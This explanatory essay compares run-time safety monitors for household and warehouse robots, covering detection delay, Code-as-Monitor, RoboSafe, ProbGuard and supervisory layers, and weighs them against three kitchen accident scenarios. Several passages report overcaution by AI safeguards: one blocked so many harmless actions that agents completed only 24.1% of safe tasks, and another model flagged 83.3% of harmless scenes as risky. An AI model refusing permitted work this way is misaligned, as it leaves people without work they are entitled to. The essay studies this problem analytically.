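A monitor consists of an observation, a condition to test, a sampling rate and an intervention. During the carry, for example, a depth camera could measure the distance to the nearest person 30 times a second, and the robot could brake whenever that distance fell below 2 meters. The arm shield that tests reachable sets every 0.004 seconds has the same four parts.

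Monitoring shortens the check-to-use gap but doesn't remove it. Suppose the monitor takes an observation every P seconds and needs C seconds to reach a verdict, after which the robot needs S seconds to stop. If the child appears just after an observation, the next one comes almost P seconds later. The longest time from the child's appearance to the robot's stop is therefore

P + C + S.

A monitor that handles one observation at a time can't sample faster than it reaches verdicts, so the sampling period P is at least as long as the test time C. The time for a slow test then counts twice, once in P and once in C.

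A test that only compares distances can be very quick, and the example below assumes it takes 0.02 seconds. A test that interprets the scene takes longer. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trained two small vision-language models to judge from an image whether a proposed action is dangerous, and the larger one takes 0.719 seconds per judgment. The table applies both tests to a robot moving at 0.8 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², while a child runs toward it at 3 m/s.

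| | Distance test | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time between observations, P | 0.03 s | 0.72 s |
| Time to reach a verdict, C | 0.02 s | 0.72 s |
| Time to stop, S | 0.40 s | 0.40 s |
| Total | 0.45 s | 1.84 s |
| Distance the child covers | 1.4 m | 5.5 m |
| Distance the robot covers | 0.2 m | 1.3 m |
| Distance needed to stop in time | 1.6 m | 6.8 m |

Most kitchens are shorter than 6.8 meters. The general-purpose reviewer that Zhu and colleagues first tried took about 20 seconds per answer, so its total time would be about 40 seconds, more than three times as long as the carry takes.

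A fast monitor also has more chances to detect something it missed. If it detects a visible child in 60% of images and its errors are independent, it has a 97% chance of detecting the child at least once in four images. The three extra images add 0.1 seconds at the fast rate and 2.2 seconds at the slow one. In practice the errors won't be independent, since a child behind an open refrigerator door won't appear in any of the images.

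Delay matters even when nothing else is moving. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of safeguards for robots and vehicles, gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s, starts braking after 0.25 seconds and slows at 1.6 m/s². It needs 0.95 meters of clearance in front of an obstacle, including a 0.2-meter margin. If it started braking after the vision-language model's delay of 1.44 seconds instead, it would need about 2.4 meters.

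### A slow model that writes a fast test

One way to avoid this delay is to have the slow model write the test and a fast program run it. *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) does this, with the model writing a test once for each subgoal, such as moving a pan to the stove.

1. GPT-4o receives images from two cameras and returns the next subgoal with its constraints. Some constraints apply throughout, such as keeping the pan level, and others apply at the end, such as having the pan above the stove.
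2. A segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, finds the objects or parts relevant to each constraint. Software reduces them to a few points, lines or surfaces in three dimensions.
3. GPT-4o receives the images again with these shapes marked and writes a short program that tests the constraints arithmetically. The program might allow the pan to tilt by up to 15 degrees.
4. While the robot moves, tracking software follows the points and the program tests their latest positions. If a constraint fails, the robot halts and GPT-4o uses the program's explanation to make a new plan.

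The tilt limit can prevent an accident because the pan tilts before the food slides out, while a limit on the distance between the food and the pan can only detect the accident afterward. Before the robot starts, the software also runs every branch of the program on the current state and requests new code if it finds an error.

Zhou and colleagues tested Code-as-Monitor on a real arm whose grasping software never updates its target. In 240 trials per method, they moved the object while the hand was reaching for it or removed it from the hand on the way. The arm failed every trial without a monitor. It succeeded in 74% of trials with DoReMi, which repeatedly queries GPT-4o about the current image, and in 95% with Code-as-Monitor. DoReMi did worst with transparent objects, succeeding in 60% to 67% of trials, compared with 90% to 93% for Code-as-Monitor.

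These trials are unusually direct evidence that a fast monitor helps, because people changed a physical scene during them. However, the trials measured task completion, and nobody was at risk. Without the monitor, the arm also had no way to respond to a change, so the comparison overstates how much a monitor would help a robot that already updates its movements.

Geometry also helped with a failure that was hard to judge from a single picture. In a simulated tea-pouring task, the researchers tilted the teapot at the wrong moment. In the disturbed trials, the arm never succeeded with DoReMi but succeeded 30% to 40% of the time with the new monitor. That rate is still low, and the underlying controller succeeded in only 20% of trials with no disturbance.

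The main weakness is that the program tests only the constraints written at the start of the subgoal. In variant A, the child arrives after the carry starts, so the software has marked no points on the child. The program could keep confirming that the pot is level while the robot drives into the child's path. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can miss problems that cause no visible displacement, such as pulling a drawer in the wrong direction, and can miss cues such as running water or sound.

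In variant B, tracking can reveal a swap that a re-check would miss. Photographs of the counter at 0 and 39 seconds look the same, but a video would show the cook replacing one pot with another. The browser defense built by Jiang and colleagues similarly records changes while the agent plans. To catch the swap, the robot would have to track "pot_1" from 0 seconds onward, with a camera that the cook doesn't block. Code-as-Monitor starts tracking when a subgoal begins, which for the grasp is at 40 seconds, 20 seconds after the cook puts down the second pot.

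### Recent actions and the next one

A monitor can also miss a hazard because it has no record of what the robot did earlier. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes a safeguard that checks each action before the robot starts it, using a record of recent actions and the current camera image. Its timing is therefore closer to a per-action re-check than to a monitor running throughout a movement.

The backward-looking part checks the record of recent actions against rules that a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes when the robot receives its instruction. Each rule links a trigger action to a response. A rule may require the response before the trigger, such as removing a fork before turning on the microwave. It may also require the response immediately after the trigger or within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If those actions violate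 a rule, the software inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan.

The forward-looking part covers the next action. The model lists the visible objects with properties such as sharpness, and the software retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of past situations. Using these cases as examples, the model writes conditions in Python. A condition might block an action if the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. If the conditions run without errors, the software adds them to the memory, which starts with eight cases.

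RoboSafe tested three language-model agents in a household simulator with dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. The agents carried out 84.1% of these instructions without a safeguard and 4.8% with RoboSafe. The paper's main result is 36.8% fewer risky outcomes than with leading alternatives.

The alternatives behind that figure differ widely. The strongest, ThinkSafe, cut the rate to 7.6%, but it blocked so many harmless actions that the agents completed only 24.1% of safe tasks. RoboSafe's main advantage over ThinkSafe is that it let the agents complete 89.0% of safe tasks, compared with 96.2% without any safeguard.

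Tasks that depend on the order of actions were harder. The agents produced a safe plan in 10.0% of these tasks without RoboSafe and 36.7% with it, which still left almost two-thirds without a safe plan.

The hazards in these tests came from the instructions. The paper describes no trial in which the scene changed after an approval, so the results don't show how often RoboSafe would catch an approval that no longer held. The physical tests were two demonstrations in which a small robot arm stopped before swinging a knife and before throwing down a wooden cube. The reported time per action rose from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. An extra 0.02 seconds is very short for a call to a large model, so the figure probably includes the time to run the Python conditions but not the time the model takes to write them.

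### The chance of staying safe

Some dangers build up slowly. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then receives a second task outside the kitchen. The safety rule is that it must not leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes with the stove on. A monitor that tests only this rule would intervene after the 10 minutes were over. ProbGuard instead estimates the chance that the robot will stay safe if it carries on.

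The method first reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. Software then counts how often each combination follows another in recorded runs. In one set of recordings, the robot went from "in the kitchen, stove off" to "in the kitchen, stove on" in 31 of 184 steps, or 16.85%. These percentages form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

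An invented example shows how the estimate works. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is outside the kitchen. At each step, it has a 60% chance of returning in time, a 30% chance of staying away a little longer and a 10% chance of exceeding the limit. If returning ends the danger, the chance p of staying safe satisfies

p = 0.6 + 0.3p,

so p = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. With a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene now, before the robot had broken the rule. Software can calculate these probabilities in advance for every state. In the household tests, looking one up kept the added time below 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.43 seconds for a new calculation.

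ProbGuard can halt the robot or add a warning to the language model's prompt. Wang and colleagues compared the two modes in a simulated household with GPT-4o mini as the planner. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. The last column is calculated assuming that no run counted as both unsafe and completed, which is consistent with the results from runs without a monitor.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Neither |
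|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Warn the planner | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

Warning the planner cut unsafe behavior by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Halting at the same threshold cut unsafe behavior by 93.60%, but the robot finished only about one task in ten. Warnings also did better on both measures than halting at a threshold of 0.5. But the planner can continue after a warning, and one run in seven still ended unsafely.

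Wang and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated self-driving car. At a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead, and in one of them only 0.01 seconds. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds, but the false-alarm rate on safe drives rose to 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

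These predictions depend on the recorded runs and the chosen facts. Wang and colleagues used only 30 runs per model, but their strongest statistical guarantee would require between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks. If none of the facts describes a pot's contents, the prediction will be the same for water and hot oil. If nobody walked into the kitchen during the recordings, the model has little basis for estimating when a child will walk in.

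### The argument for moving safety to run time

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* that robots need supervision throughout an action because an action that was permissible at the start can become unsafe, for example if a person enters the workspace or the arm presses too hard. They propose a software layer between the planner and the robot that checks each request, monitors the action and can pause it, undo it or hand control to a person. Because the rules sit outside the planner, an operator can change them for a new building without changing the planner.

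In simulation, when a violation arose during an action, the action continued unsafely in 100% of cases with approaches that only filter requests beforehand, including one modeled on RoboGuard, and in 22.2% with the proposed monitoring layer. The layer detected 61.3% of the violations and recovered from 90.7% of simulated failures.

The measured detection rate of 61.3% is weak evidence about real monitors, because it mostly reproduces an assumption. The researchers preset the chance of detection at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% depending on the simulated setting, for an average of 60%. The filters scored zero because they have no monitor. The layer detected only 24.8% of violations in which people came too close, because it responded to them only in settings designated for shared use with people.

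In this design, neither the monitor nor the first check on incoming requests makes up for the loss of the other. When the researchers removed the monitor in the same experiment, every violation during an action continued. When they removed the first check instead, the share of unauthorized requests that the system blocked fell from 97.2% to 50.9%.

STATE16's founder and chief executive, Or, reaches a similar position from a different starting point. He argues that a model's confidence in an action is no evidence that the action is safe. In his warehouse example, an outdated map doesn't show a pallet, and the planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle where it sits. The instruction is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the command because it relies on the same map. Every component works normally as the robot drives toward the pallet. Or calls this a silent failure and proposes an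 independent layer that authorizes each action just before the robot commits to it. That layer would have to check both that the action looks safe on the map and that the robot's information is reliable enough for that action.

He also proposes measuring the share of unsafe actions that receive an intervention separately from the share that receive one in time. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 unsafe actions, but 30 of those alarms come after the robot has committed to the action, the rates are 90% and 60%. The distinction would matter for ProbGuard's 0.01-second warning, but Or's review includes no measurements of a working layer.

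Both proposals support putting more effort into run-time protection, but neither supports dropping earlier checks. Qin and colleagues still filter requests, and Or's authorization happens before execution.

### What a monitor learns too late

A plan checker can catch some mistakes before the robot moves. Suppose the sink is full of dishes at 0 seconds. A checker with an accurate map could find that the robot will have nowhere to put the pot. A monitor that tests only the current movement would find nothing wrong with the grasp or the carry, so the robot would reach the sink with a pot it couldn't put down. Shakey's triangle tables avoided this problem by listing the conditions that later steps would need.

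Checking a plan up front can also catch actions in the wrong order. If a plan turns on the microwave before removing a fork, a checker can find the error by reading the list of actions. A monitor with the right rule can still stop the robot from turning on the microwave, but by then the robot is in the middle of the task. Monitoring works less well for a rule that the stove must be off within two steps, because the robot doesn't violate the rule until the stove has been on too long.

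The chopping board in variant C leaves even less time to react. A monitor might detect the board's first movement after the robot lifts the pot, but an object falling from a 0.9-meter counter reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds. The distance test in the earlier example needed up to 0.45 seconds to stop the robot, and the board would keep falling even after the arm stopped. To prevent the accident, the monitor would have to detect before the lift that the pot was supporting the board.

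Other harms appear long after the robot has finished. If it cuts salad with a knife that has touched raw chicken, someone may fall ill the next day, even if every sensor reading during the cutting looked normal. Choi and colleagues found that general-purpose models were better at flagging obvious hazards such as fire than at flagging contamination or chemical exposure.

Undoing an action is also unreliable. In the simulation by Qin and colleagues, attempts to return to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions had nothing to reverse.

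### False alarms and unsafe stops

A monitor that intervenes too often can make a robot useless. Choi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of harmless scenes as risky. In simulated household tasks, it flagged 88.2% of the dangerous steps, but only 22.2% of its alarms were correct. Their own models raised fewer false alarms but were still unreliable. The larger one judged 54.3% of 329 real-world test cases correctly, while people judged 85.6% of a sample of those cases correctly.

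Frequent testing multiplies the problem. During the 12-second carry, the vision-language model in the delay table would make about 16 judgments. If each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%.

A distance test running 30 times a second would make 360 judgments in 12 seconds. If each judgment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 97%. The true chance would be lower, because consecutive images are similar and real errors tend to come in clusters. An engineer could reduce false alarms by requiring three detections in a row before the robot stops, but that would add 0.07 seconds to this test's delay and 1.44 seconds to the delay of a slower monitor that makes a judgment every 0.72 seconds.

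After an alarm, the planner also needs information about what is wrong. Choi and colleagues gave several language models the output of different safeguards and compared the response each model chose with one that people had selected. The responses matched 90.4% of the time when the safeguard had correctly identified both the type of risk and its source, and 28.4% of the time when it had both wrong.

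Stopping can be the wrong response even to a correct alarm. If the supervisory layer proposed by Qin and colleagues crashes, the robot halts all actions by default, which they acknowledge can cause failures when time is critical. A robot carrying a pot of hot oil might do better to hold it level and continue slowly to the nearest clear counter. The robot can choose this fallback only if it has identified the counter before the alarm, which is a reason to keep some planning before execution.

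Anyone who can trigger a stop can halt the work without touching the software. How much control this gives them depends on how the robot responds to the stop. If it brakes until its path is clear, a person can block it only while standing there. If every alarm leads to a new plan, and planning takes about 30 seconds, someone who steps in front of the robot twice a minute could keep it from reaching the sink. Under SafeGate's rule of rejecting all further actions after a violation, they could end the task by stepping in front of the robot once. They could also choose where the robot stops, for example in a doorway that other people need to use.

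### Four defenses against the three kitchen accidents

In the table below, "experiment" means researchers have tested the defense on a comparable problem, and "argument" means the entry follows from the order of events and from what the defense checks. None of the experiments reproduced these accidents exactly. The failsafe trials used stationary arms near people. The evidence that a monitor can respond to a person comes from EvoPlan's office trials, in which someone stepped in front of a wheeled robot. *EnvTrap* tested its guard against hazards set up before the robot started. The lunar rover read serial plates in a simulation where the inventory was already wrong.

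| Defense | A: a child enters during the carry | B: the cook swaps in a pot of hot oil | C: a chopping board leans on the pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front check | Misses the child, who arrives 18 seconds after the approval (argument) | Misses the swap unless a newer reading reveals the pot's identity or contents (argument) | Misses the board, which arrives after the approval (argument) |
| Per-action re-check | Misses the child, because the path is clear when the carry starts (argument) | Catches the swap if the robot can read a unique plate (experiment) or measure the temperature (argument) | Catches the danger if a model predicts the fall; the *EnvTrap* guard prevented most accidents across its hazards (experiment) |
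| Failsafe motion | Stops the robot before contact if the sensors detect the child and the assumed speed is high enough (experiment) | Misses the oil, because the test covers only positions and movement (argument) | Misses the danger, because the board moves only after the lift (argument) |
| Continuous monitor | Stops or reroutes the robot if the monitor tests for people and reacts in time (experiment) | Catches the swap if the monitor has tracked the pot since the snapshot (argument) | Helps only if the monitor predicts the fall before the lift (argument) |
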